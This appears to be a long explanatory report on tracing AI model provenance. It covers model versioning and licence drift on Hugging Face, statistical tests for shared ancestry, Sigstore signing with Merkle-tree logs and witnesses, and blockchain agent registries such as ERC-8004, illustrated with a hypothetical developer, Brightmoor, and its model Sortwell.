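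Even when owners used version numbers, users could not infer from them whether the training data, the configuration or something else had changed. In ordinary software, a change from 1.4 to 2.0 usually means that something may stop working, while a change to 1.5 means a smaller update. On Hugging Face, major versions involved more changes on average, 31 compared with 10 for minor versions. But when Ajibode and colleagues sorted the changes into nine categories, they found no statistically significant difference between major and minor versions in the kinds of change.

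Tags could solve much of this problem, but few owners use them. In data from November 2023, Castaño and colleagues found release tags on only about 550 of some 380,000 models. They analyzed releases from 127 models with at least five each, and found that the owners tended to save large updates for a release, particularly to documentation. These owners are probably more careful than most, so their habits are weak evidence about the rest of the site.

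For the wider catalogue, Castaño and colleagues took a random sample of 50,000 models and used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort more than 200,000 commits by type. They compared its classifications with their own on samples of 35 commits and adjusted the instructions until the two agreed closely. This is a small check for such a large dataset.

Most models hardly change after publication. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023), an earlier study by the same team, found that 71% had fewer than five commits. The average gap between commits was 52.6 days, but the median was only 27 minutes, which suggests that owners typically upload a model in a short burst and then leave it alone. A long history does not prove careful maintenance. One repository had 97,237 commits, and the study attributed most such extreme totals to software that committed automatically,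 for instance after every training step. Among the 100 most popular models, the largest totals from real development were much lower, such as 108 for the language model BLOOM.

The risk of following the main branch is therefore concentrated in the minority of models that people actively maintain, which are also the ones a business is most likely to use.

### Missing cards and changed licences

Laufer and colleagues used Hugging Face's public interface to collect the fields and any model cards for all 1.86 million models. About 67% of the models had a card. The median card length was 2,073 characters, or roughly 240 words, which is enough for a summary but not for a serious account of training and testing.

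Models with declared relatives almost always had a card, and most models without a card had no declared relatives. This is to be expected, since the field for naming a parent is part of the card. The third of models without cards could therefore include many undeclared descendants. Laufer and colleagues counted only declared links, so their family trees give a lower bound on the links between models, provided the declarations are true.

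Documentation also gets thinner from one generation to the next. On average, a descendant's card was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of descendants had cards labelled as automatically generated. Only the descendant's owner can explain what the extra training was for, and a template will not contain that, though a shorter card is reasonable if the parent's card covers everything else. Training data was even harder to trace in the earlier sample of language models, where Ajibode and colleagues found that only 15.6% of releases had any information about it in their repositories.

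Licences often changed as well. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parents and descendants and found different licences in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000. Some of these changes are legal. For example, the MIT licence allows people to reuse a model in a product with stricter terms. But the most common change was from restrictive licences to permissive ones.

Google's Gemma licence, for instance, requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include a copy of the agreement, and prohibits certain uses, such as sexual chatbots. When descendants of Gemma models had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. Other owners replaced a licence that forbids commercial use with one that allows it. A company that read only the descendant's card could unknowingly break the original terms by building a product on the model.

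Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Carelessness may be just as important. Hugging Face offers owners a menu of common licences, and somebody publishing a weekend project could pick a familiar one without reading the parent model's terms. The site could catch such mistakes by warning owners when their choice differs from the parent's licence, but a warning would not stop somebody who had deliberately left the parent out.

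### Testing for a shared ancestor

If an owner does not declare a model's parent, the weights may still show where the model came from. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether two models started training from separate sets of random numbers.

The test depends on the order of a model's internal units. These units can swap places without affecting the model's answers, as long as their connections move with them. In two models that started separately, the order is arbitrary, so the fifth unit in one is no more likely to resemble the fifth unit in the other than to resemble any other unit there. A fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's order.

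The investigator first compares the weights of models A and B unit by unit to measure their similarity, then shuffles A's units and measures it again, many times over. The original order of A should match B far better than the shuffled orders if the models share an ancestor, and no better if they are unrelated.

With 99 shuffled copies, there are 100 versions of A. If the original is more similar to B than all the copies are, the p-value is 1/100, so two unrelated models would produce such a result at most 1% of the time, whatever data their developers had used. Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

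A 1% error rate is low for checking a single suspected match but high for searching the whole catalogue. Someone who compared one model with 10,000 unrelated ones could expect up to 100 false matches, so they would need a much stricter threshold.

The guarantee also holds only if both models have the same basic design and nobody has tried to defeat the test. Someone who copied a model could defeat it by shuffling the units before publishing. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that first works out which units in the two models correspond, so it can handle shuffled units and different designs. It found the parts of Llama 3.2 3B that Meta had taken from the larger Llama 3.1 8B. The second test performed well in their experiments, but its error rate has no mathematical guarantee.

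Both tests need the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses only the models' answers. It counts how often a suspected descendant continues a text in the same way as the supposed parent, and compares this with the agreement between the parent and unrelated models. On more than 600 models, 90–95% of the pairs it flagged were parent and descendant, and it found 80–90% of all such pairs. Its flags are accurate enough to start an investigation but not to settle one.

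A positive result from Zhu and colleagues' tests does not show which model came first, or whether both came from a third model. An investigator needs dates to determine that, and a repository's commit history is an obvious place to look for them, unless the owner has squashed it.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Within days, a little-known group called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built it from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model by Alibaba, rather than training it from scratch. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), the group measured how widely the weights varied in certain parts of each layer and compared the patterns. The correlation between the two models was 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. HonestAGI argued that such patterns survive long periods of further training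 and that Huawei had enlarged Alibaba's model by copying parts of it, a technique known as upcycling.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation the day after it appeared. It said that it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model, that the design contained important innovations of its own, and that it had trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. It acknowledged that some of the published code drew on other open-source projects and said it had kept the copyright notices the licences required, which would explain why Alibaba's name appeared in some of the files. Reusing code to run a model is common and does not show that anyone copied the weights.

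Critics of the allegation also attacked the method, reporting that other pairs of models from different companies scored highly on the same measure. A high correlation might therefore reflect only similar designs and training methods. This is a serious weakness, because without knowing how often unrelated models reach 0.927, a reader cannot convert HonestAGI's similarity score into the kind of error rate that Zhu and colleagues' p-values provide.

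Shortly afterwards, an anonymous author who claimed to work on the Pangu team published a detailed letter accusing colleagues of copying Qwen models under pressure to catch up with competitors. An anonymous account is weak evidence unless documents or other witnesses confirm it.

The correlation justified further investigation but did not prove copying, and Huawei's denial gave outsiders nothing they could test. Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows others to modify the model and sell the result if they keep the required notices. Huawei could therefore have used it openly and legally, so the dispute was mainly about whether Huawei's account of Pangu's origin was true.

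A family tree based on declarations could not have helped, because Huawei declared no parent model. Zhu and colleagues' second test would have been a better starting point than a correlation, because it can compare models of different designs. Huawei could also have released copies of the weights from the first days of training, which would look almost random if the model had been trained from scratch. These copies would be far more convincing if Huawei had published their hashes at the time, somewhere it could not later edit them.

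## Signed models in a public append-only log

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, runs a public log of signatures. Developers have been able to use it for AI models too since April 2025, when the project released the first stable version of its model-signing tool. An entry shows which account signed a particular set of files, and when. The log is append-only, so outsiders can detect it if the keeper removes or changes an old entry.

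### From website certificates to models

The technique comes from website security. Before a browser trusts a bank's website, it checks a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that vouches that the site belongs to the bank. In 2011 attackers hacked one of these companies, DigiNotar. Criminals can use certificates from a hacked authority to impersonate other people's sites, and the bank might never learn that someone had issued a false certificate in its name.

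The response was Certificate Transparency, a system of public append-only logs of certificates. Banks and other site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling also describe the aim of having browsers eventually refuse any certificate missing from the logs. Authorities would then have to log every certificate they issue.

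The logs give a site's owner a chance to notice a false certificate and hold the authority that issued it to account, as Meiklejohn and colleagues explain, but they do not stop the authority from issuing one. Sigstore applied the same idea to software after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which hackers hid malicious code in a company's routine updates. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer then helped adapt it to AI models.

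Models need the protection because they are easy to tamper with. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, which could have let strangers upload files under other people's names. Some of the site's maintainers have access to hundreds of models, so a single stolen token could do a lot of damage. An employee of a model-sharing site, or someone who had broken into it, could also replace a file directly. Other attackers set up accounts that imitate well-known organisations.

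Google points out that different teams, potentially at different companies, usually handle a large model's training, its fine-tuning and its integration into an application. Each hand-over gives an attacker an opportunity, so Google recommends checking the signature whenever somebody uploads a model, deploys it or trains it further.

Signing works well against an attacker who replaces a file after the developer has signed it, but it does not protect against damage done before signing. In 2024, ByteDance reportedly fired an intern for interfering with a training run, and a signature on the resulting weights would still have been valid.

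### Signing and checking a model

When Brightmoor signs Sortwell's March weights, the tool goes through six steps:

1. It computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It asks a Brightmoor employee to log in through Google, Microsoft or GitHub. An automated training system can use its own platform's login instead.
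4. It creates a new pair of keys and sends the public one to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority issues a certificate that links this key to the employee's account and is typically valid for only 10 minutes.
5. It signs the manifest with the secret key.
6. It sends the signature, the certificate and a hash to Sigstore's public log, Rekor, which returns a proof that the entry is in the log.

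The tool saves the manifest, signature, certificate and proof in one small file, known as a bundle. Brightmoor publishes the bundle alongside the weights.

Brightmoor never needs the secret key again. With older methods, a developer has to guard the same key for years, and a thief who copies it can sign malicious files in the developer's name. Sigstore removes this risk, although a thief could still break into the employee's account. The certificate soon expires, but users can still check the model because a trusted timestamp shows that Brightmoor signed it while the certificate was valid. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore says that users can check a model "at any time".

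To check the model, the housing office downloads the weights and the bundle, then tells the tool which account it expects to have signed the model and which company provides that account's login. The tool verifies the signature, the certificate and the log's proof. It also hashes the downloaded files again and compares them with the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this with Granite, a language model from IBM. The check succeeded at first, then failed after the demonstrator deleted the configuration file, even though the weights had not changed.

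The housing office has to know the right account in advance. Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, complains that newer signing systems no longer include a way for users to learn whose key to trust, which the older system PGP at least attempts to provide. Sigstore replaces the key with an account name, which is easier to recognise, but users still have to know which name to trust. An impostor who signs as "releases@brightmoor-ai" also gets a valid signature, and the office will accept that signature if it copied the name from the impostor's page.

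Checking also depends on the software that does it. In January 2026 Red Hat (2026) recorded a flaw in Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing other kinds of software. An attacker could construct a bundle that passed Cosign's check even though its log entry belonged to something else. The flaw was in Cosign, not the log, but a user with an affected version could not have told such a bundle from a valid one. Versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 fixed the flaw.

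Signing takes little time for small models. Meiklejohn and colleagues signed Google's gemma-2b, a 14-gigabyte folder, in 1.36 seconds on a powerful server. Llama-3.1-405B, with 2.3 terabytes of files, took 32 minutes. Hashing took nearly all of that time and was limited mostly by disk speed, while the remaining steps took about half a second for any model. Users also have to hash the files, so checking a very large model on an ordinary computer would take the housing office some time.

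The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that developers sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter the weights between the end of training and publication. It also suggests a second signature at publication to record that the company meant to release the model.

### How the log proves that it contains an entry

Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses any number of entries into a single hash. Take a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, and write H for the hash function and + for joining two hashes end to end. The log builds the tree from the bottom up:

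- It hashes each entry: a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C) and d = H(D).
- It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair: ab = H(a + b) and cd = H(c + d).
- It does the same with the two results: root = H(ab + cd).

The log then signs the root together with the number of entries. This signed statement is known as a checkpoint.

If Brightmoor's entry is C, the log can prove it to the housing office by sending only d and ab. The office hashes C to get c, hashes c and d together to get cd, and then hashes ab and cd together to get a root. If this matches the signed root, C is in the log. The office does not need to see A, B or D. Changing a single character of C would change c, cd and the root, so the log could not substitute another entry without finding two inputs with the same hash.

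An inclusion proof, which shows that an entry is in the log, contains one hash for each level of the tree below the root. Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so a proof needs two hashes for a log of four entries and 20 for a log of 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, the larger proof is 640 bytes. Without a tree, a proof would need the hashes of all 1,048,576 entries, which take up more than 33 million bytes. A log of four billion entries would need only 32 hashes per proof.

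The office can check the proof without contacting the log if it trusts the log's public key. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* advises users to save the proof with the model instead of requesting it again. This helps anyone who may need the evidence in a few years, because Sigstore plans to start a new log periodically and close the old one to new entries.

### How the log proves that it has kept old entries

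An inclusion proof shows that an entry belongs to a particular tree, but not whether the log's keeper has dropped other entries since the previous checkpoint. A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log contains every entry in an older version, in the same order.

Suppose the office saved the root of the four-entry log, and the keeper has since added E and F. The keeper hashes each new entry to get e and f, then hashes those together to get ef = H(e + f). The new root is H(old root + ef). To prove consistency, the keeper only has to send ef. The office hashes its saved root together with ef and compares the result with the new root. If the keeper had deleted B or altered its timestamp, the first four entries would no longer produce the saved root, and the keeper would have no valid proof to send.

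The calculation is more complicated when the old number of entries is not a power of two. For a log that has grown from three entries to four, the proof consists of the hashes ab, c and d. The office uses ab and c to rebuild the old root, H(ab + c), and all three to rebuild the new one. Even so, no consistency proof for a log of 1,048,576 entries needs more than 21 hashes.

A keeper can also leave out an entry it had promised to add. In Certificate Transparency, a log may give a website a signed promise before it has added the certificate to the tree. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, explains that anyone who has seen the promise can later demand an inclusion proof. If the log cannot provide one, the signed promise is evidence that it failed to add the certificate as promised.

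### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest keeper could get around all these checks with a split-view attack, which involves maintaining two trees and showing them to different people. Suppose an attacker controls both the log and Sigstore's certificate authority, and signs a poisoned copy of Sortwell's weights in Brightmoor's name. The attacker enters this signature only in the tree that the housing office sees. Brightmoor watches the other tree and finds nothing suspicious. Each tree grows correctly from one checkpoint to the next, so both Brightmoor and the office receive valid proofs.

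Brightmoor and the office could expose the attack by comparing checkpoints, because the keeper would have signed two different roots for the same number of entries. A company and its customer are unlikely to do this, but independent witnesses can do it for them. A witness stores the last checkpoint it saw and requires a consistency proof before it signs the next one. Once a witness has signed a checkpoint from one tree, the keeper cannot produce a valid proof connecting it to a checkpoint from the other.

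If the office and Brightmoor both require signatures from at least three of the same five witnesses, any two checkpoints they accept will share at least one witness. The keeper could then maintain two trees only if at least one witness helped it cheat. A blockchain addresses the same problem by having many computers keep the record, whereas Sigstore runs its public log itself and relies on outsiders to check it.

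The public log did not have witnessing built in when the signing tool came out, so Google's claim at the time that the log made split-view attacks impossible was too strong. Sigstore was still promising to add witnesses "soon" when it launched a redesigned log, Rekor v2, in October 2025. Sigstore's release notes of 10 November include the line "Enable log witnessing".

Many developers may still lack this protection. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that Sigstore's default settings send other users' signatures to the original log, and that NVIDIA had to choose the new one explicitly. The housing office also benefits from witnesses' signatures only if its software checks for them. Josefsson does not consider Sigstore's single central log a major problem, because monitors and witnesses watch over it, which is reasonable if enough of them do.

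Witnesses check that the log's past entries have not been changed or removed, but they do not know which entries are genuine. If a thief signs a model from the Brightmoor employee's account, only Brightmoor can recognise the entry as false. Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the documentation for its edition of the signing tool, therefore tells developers to watch the log for entries under their own identity.

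Monitoring the log for unexpected signatures has been difficult in practice. NVIDIA wanted to monitor it for signatures on AICR, one of its software projects, but the original log's search index did not cover the automated identity that signs AICR. The company would have had to read all Sigstore users' entries, and its scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. The redesigned log lets a monitor read 256 entries at a time, which makes a scan roughly a hundred times faster, so a single program can keep up. Small developers would probably need a ready-made monitoring service, and Sigstore offers a monitoring program.

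### What a valid entry proves

A valid entry proves that somebody with access to a particular account signed a particular set of files at a particular time. If the tenant's lawyer obtained a copy of Sortwell's March weights, she could use the entry as evidence that Brightmoor's account had signed exactly those files. Brightmoor could not backdate or remove the entry, whereas on Hugging Face it could erase the March commit with a super-squash.

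However, the log would not help her find the weights, because it holds hashes and signatures but no model files. Rekor v2 does not store the signed manifests either, and Sigstore tells users to keep those themselves. A reader therefore cannot look up "Sortwell" or "version 2.0" in the log. If Brightmoor had deleted both the weights and the bundle, the lawyer might be able to show only that its account had signed something in March.

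A log entry does not show that a model is safe. Meiklejohn and colleagues write that a signature by itself gives the user "no information about what a model actually does" or how the developer made it. CoSAI warns that signing does not guarantee good performance or fairness.

CoSAI is less careful when it claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". A signature could help Brightmoor if someone else had altered the weights. But if Brightmoor's own weights were at fault, the signature would help a claimant by proving that Brightmoor had released them.

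A log entry does not prove that a model's stated training history is true. CoSAI distinguishes among claims about a file's integrity, about how the developer produced it, and about its properties, such as a test score. A developer can sign all three kinds, but any of them may be false. CoSAI's answer is that users will stop trusting a signer who lies. This works only if somebody discovers the lie, and outsiders rarely see the training data.

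Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which a developer puts its training data in a specially designed Merkle tree and publishes the root. The developer could later prove that a particular document was or was not in the tree without revealing the others. A newspaper that suspected the developer of copying its articles could ask about each one. The method is fast enough to be practical. Building a tree of 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and proving or checking a single entry took tens of microseconds.

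But the developer could publish the root of one dataset and train on another. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a trusted regulator inspect the data, or that secure hardware attest to what went into the training. Mathematical proofs that a developer trained on certain data also exist, but when they wrote, nobody had shown that such proofs could work for large models with a reasonable amount of computation.

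A developer can also leave some versions unsigned. Brightmoor could sign the March weights but not the compressed copy it made in June, and the log would not show the omission. Browsers can refuse certificates that are not in a log, which pressures every certificate authority to log the certificates it issues. No comparable program stands between AI developers and their users, although a customer could refuse to run unsigned models on its own computers.

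A developer could also sign two different models and call both of them version 1.0. The log accepts both entries, and the tool checks only the bundle it receives. Two users could therefore get different models under the same version number, although Google claims that with a public log "any user would get the exact same model", and Meiklejohn and colleagues make a similar claim about each version. The second entry would be visible to a monitor, but somebody would have to notice it and work out that both entries were for the same version.

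Finally, an entry does not prove that a service runs the signed model. Brightmoor could sign the March weights but run the June copy. Customers could detect this only with evidence from its servers, such as the attestations that Apple combines with its own log. The log would also not cover the September instruction about damp unless Brightmoor kept the system prompt in the signed folder.

### Who signs models

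The log is optional even for developers who use the signing tool. They can sign with an ordinary key or certificate instead, and in that case they do not have to create a public entry. The main adopters have made different choices:

| Publisher or site | What it signs | Whose identity users check | Public log entry | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's NGC Catalog | All models that NVIDIA publishes there | NVIDIA, through its certificate | Not mentioned in NVIDIA's instructions | In regular use since March 2025 |
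| IBM | Granite models | An IBM account | Yes, through Sigstore | Experimental |
| Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data | Models that users upload | The uploader's Kaggle account | Yes, through Sigstore | Prototype in July 2025 |

NVIDIA has gone furthest in bringing model signing into ordinary use. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, each signed model has a badge on its page, and users can download the signature and verify it. But if NVIDIA does not log its signatures, outsiders cannot list everything it has signed, and it would be harder to notice if someone signed models with a stolen NVIDIA key. An example page shows the badge on Meta's Llama 3.1, where the signature confirms that NVIDIA published that copy but not that it matches Meta's original.

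IBM's models come closer to the full Sigstore procedure. IBM's *Signature verification* gives users the exact account to check, Granite.Preview@ibm.com, which resolves Josefsson's complaint for anyone who reads IBM's page. Before verifying, users must make sure they have not added, removed or changed any files. IBM warns that the feature is experimental and may change in ways that break existing procedures.

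The Open Source Security Foundation's case study *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle signed models automatically during upload and displayed the result of its own check. This approach would help small developers most, because they would not have to learn anything about signing. However, a thief with an uploader's password would get an automatic signature too, and the uploader could discover the theft from the log only if they checked it.

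Sigstore also designed the tool so that Hugging Face could build it in. In the case study, OpenSSF names NGC and Kaggle, but not Hugging Face, as sites that had integrated model signing. Owners on Hugging Face can still upload a bundle like any other file. Red Hat distributes the tool as a technology preview. Its version can also sign models packaged as container images, a common format for deploying software.

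### Standards

Since the tool's release, several groups have worked on common formats so that one company's software can check another's signatures. The most widely used format for models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues presented in June 2025 in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. NVIDIA uses OMS, which works with both Sigstore and ordinary keys.

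CoSAI recommends OMS in its paper, which its governing board approved in September 2025. The paper, which is guidance and not a formal standard, describes three levels of maturity. NVIDIA and IBM sign at the lowest level, where a signature covers only the files and the signer's identity. At the second level, a model's signature would also link to those of its parent models. This could identify the exact version of a parent, which Hugging Face's family trees don't record. The third level adds signed details about how the developer trained and tested the model, which a customer's software could check against the customer's own rules.

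The IETF has produced a more general design called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, extends Certificate Transparency to signed statements of any kind about a product. The log's operator checks that a statement meets the log's published rules, adds it to the log and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof.

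Under this design, people other than the developer can also make statements about a product. Brightmoor could register the release of Sortwell, an outside tester could register its results, and Castellan could later register a recall. A reader could see all three in order, which neither Hugging Face nor Sigstore's model-signing tool offers. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that "Transparency does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable." They wrote the document for software in general, so an AI registry would have to decide which statements to require.

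When Meiklejohn and colleagues chose a system for signing models, they passed over SCITT partly because its developers did not yet consider it ready for production. Its architecture became a Proposed Standard in June 2026, according to the IETF working group's page, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. A companion document on how programs should communicate with a SCITT log had reached the final editing stage.

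A third document, *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), is much more ambitious but has no official standing. It proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data through the weights, any compressed copy and the deployment to each individual answer. Each record contains a hash of the previous one. The signature on an answer would cover the time, the request, the answer and the hash of the weights that the provider says it used.

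This is close to the tag that Cesarano and Monperrus wanted on every answer, and it would help the tenant's lawyer. She could check which weights Brightmoor claimed to have used when Sortwell ranked the letter on 4 October. If Brightmoor had named the wrong weights, its signature would be evidence that it had made the false claim. But the deployment record has no field for the system prompt, so the September instruction might still be missing.

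Sharif submitted the proposal to the IETF as an individual draft on 31 March 2026, and its stated expiry date of 2 October 2026 has passed. The draft does not require providers to put their records in a public log. It recommends replacing the keys that sign answers at least once a month and removing each old key from the provider's public list 30 days later. By the time the lawyer looked in December, the key for 4 October would probably be gone from the list, and she would have to ask Brightmoor for it.

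## Blockchain registries: SingularityNET and ERC-8004

Many independent computers store a blockchain and agree on what to add, so it has no single keeper, unlike Sigstore's log. Two projects use the Ethereum blockchain to register AI services. SingularityNET is a marketplace where developers sell them for cryptocurrency. ERC-8004 is a newer standard for registering AI agents. It had more than half a million registrations by September 2026, but most of those that researchers have examined do not describe a usable service.

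### How SingularityNET stores a service

SingularityNET's registry is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that follows fixed, published rules. According to SingularityNET's code repository, the registry lists organisations, their services and "type repositories", and users can search it by organisation, service name or tag.

Every byte stored on Ethereum costs money, so the contract keeps only a short entry for each service. The description is in a separate file on IPFS, a network of computers that share files. IPFS finds a file by its content address, which is derived from the file's hash. Unlike an ordinary web address, a content address identifies one exact file, so an edited description gets a new address.

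Customers can therefore check a copy of the description from any source against its address. SingularityNET tells developers to do this because an attacker who controls a customer's IPFS software could otherwise supply a false description.

The description contains the service's display name, network addresses, price and payment details. Its "version" field gives the version of the file format, and "model_ipfs_hash" is the address of an archive that specifies how other programs communicate with the service, so neither field identifies the AI model, despite their names.

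### One update

Suppose Brightmoor lists Sortwell on SingularityNET, and in March it raises the price at the same time as it installs the new weights. The update has five steps:

1. Brightmoor writes a new description with the new price and adds it to IPFS, which gives it a new content address.
2. From its Ethereum account, Brightmoor sends a transaction telling the registry to replace the old address with the new one.
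3. The contract checks that this account may edit Brightmoor's services, then stores the new address as the current entry.
4. Ethereum's computers add the transaction to a dated block.
5. Customers' software that looks up Sortwell now gets the new address, and through it the new description.

The transaction that registered the old address is still in its original block, so the tenant's lawyer could read the address there and request the old file from IPFS. If she found a copy, she could prove that it matched the original, even if it came from one of Brightmoor's competitors. Comparing the two files would show her that the price rose in March, but it would not show her the new weights, because the description has no field for them.

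Brightmoor could also delete Sortwell's entry. The registry would then stop listing the service, but the earlier transactions would remain. The registry's current entries are values in a program and can be edited, while the blockchain permanently keeps every instruction that changed them.

The history is much less useful if nobody keeps the old files. IPFS does not guarantee storage, and a file becomes unavailable once the last computer holding it deletes it or goes offline. If Brightmoor had hosted the only copy of the old description and taken it offline, the lawyer could not retrieve it from its address. She could prove that a description had existed and when Brightmoor replaced it, but she could not recover the text from its hash.

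### The chain and the central copy

SingularityNET's documentation describes three ways for a customer's software to get a service's description. It can receive the file directly, fetch it by content address, or look up the service's name in the registry contract. Only the registry lookup queries the blockchain.

People who browse the SingularityNET marketplace may never query the registry on the blockchain. Built on Cardano's *SingularityNET*, an undated third-party guide, reports that a centralised copy of the registry was in use to avoid the delays and cost of querying Ethereum. API Evangelist's *SingularityNET* describes an ordinary web interface for finding services. Anyone could detect a false copy by comparing it with the blockchain, but a visitor looking for a translation service is unlikely to.

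Users also depend on the project to tell them which contract to read. SingularityNET's repository lists three registry addresses on Ethereum's main network, apparently for successive versions of the contract. Someone tracing a service over several years might have to search all three.

### How ERC-8004 works

ERC-8004 is meant to help AI agents from different companies find and assess one another without a prior relationship. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025. Its authors came from the cryptocurrency wallet company MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to Singh (2026). The standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and soon spread to other blockchains, each with its own copy of the registries.

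The standard defines three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token that its owner can transfer. The token points to a registration file, which contains the agent's name, a description and the addresses where other programs can reach it.
- The reputation registry records ratings from the agent's clients, with optional tags such as "uptime" and a link to further evidence.
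- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat the task, or check a mathematical proof or an attestation from secure hardware, and then post a result between 0 and 100.

The third registry is still largely a plan. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no working copy of it on the three blockchains they studied up to 13 May 2026. Without it, clients have to rely on agents' descriptions of themselves and on ratings.

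A draft of the standard published by Ethereum states that "On-chain pointers and hashes cannot be deleted, ensuring audit trail integrity". This is true of the pointers, but the standard lets owners choose where to store the file they point to, and that choice determines how much of the history survives.

| Location of the registration file | When the owner edits it | What an outsider can recover later |
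|---|---|---|
| On the blockchain, inside the pointer | New transaction | Every past version |
| IPFS | New content address and new transaction | Every past address, and the files that somebody kept |
| An ordinary website | No transaction, if the web address stays the same | Only copies that somebody saved |

Xiong and colleagues report that on BNB Smart Chain, a cheaper alternative to Ethereum, 81% of agents had the whole file inside the pointer. On Base, a blockchain built by Coinbase, 27% of agents used a secure web address and only 5% used IPFS. Owners of agents that use a web address can rewrite their descriptions at any time without leaving a trace on the blockchain.

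The registration file has no required field for the AI model. Each network address can have a version, but it refers to the communication protocol, much like SingularityNET's misleading field. However, the identity registry lets owners store extra labelled values on the blockchain, and every change produces a dated record. Brightmoor could register the hashes of Sortwell's weights and system prompt there. The lawyer would then see the March, June and September changes in order, although she would still need evidence from the servers to confirm that Brightmoor ran what it had registered.

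In the November sale, Brightmoor would transfer the token to Castellan, and the blockchain would show which account owned Sortwell on any date. But it would identify owners only by account number, so the lawyer would need other evidence that the October account belonged to Brightmoor.

### Empty registrations

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch to 13 May. They then downloaded the registration files and checked whether each used the standard's format and listed at least one service. Roughly 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents (about 7%) passed.

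| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left without ratings after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

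The study's abstract calls the listed services "live", but the researchers counted what the files declared and describe no test of whether the services responded. The number of working agents could therefore be even lower.

The empty registrations differ by blockchain. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no file address. On BNB Smart Chain, most files were in the right format but listed no service, and many were copies. One description, of an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent", was used for 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain.

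*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 registrations on Ethereum, all made in less than eight hours on the first day. When Liu checked them later, only 2,144 had a file address, and only 72 of those addresses led to a readable registration file. Most of the others returned web pages or error messages instead of the structured data a program would expect.

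Many owners probably never intended to return to their agents after registering them. On Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, fewer than 2% of agents had a new file address after registration, compared with 15% on Base. Across the three blockchains, 77% of later updates, including replies to reviews, came within a day of registration. Even a perfect record of changes is of little use for agents whose owners never update them.

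But some bulk registrations look legitimate. A platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate accounts, as a service that registers agents for other people would.

### Coordinated ratings

A new blockchain account needs a little currency to pay its first fees. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account back to whoever had first sent it money, and flagged reviewers whose trails led to the same source. A shared source suggests fraud but doesn't prove it, because customers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange can also share one. The researchers excluded smart contracts as sources but do not describe excluding exchanges, so some of the flagged reviewers may be unrelated.

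The behaviour of some groups is much harder to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. Only one of the accounts made any further transactions. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain.

If the flagging is right, only about 6,000 of the 173,473 agents had any ratings from reviewers outside these groups. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain.

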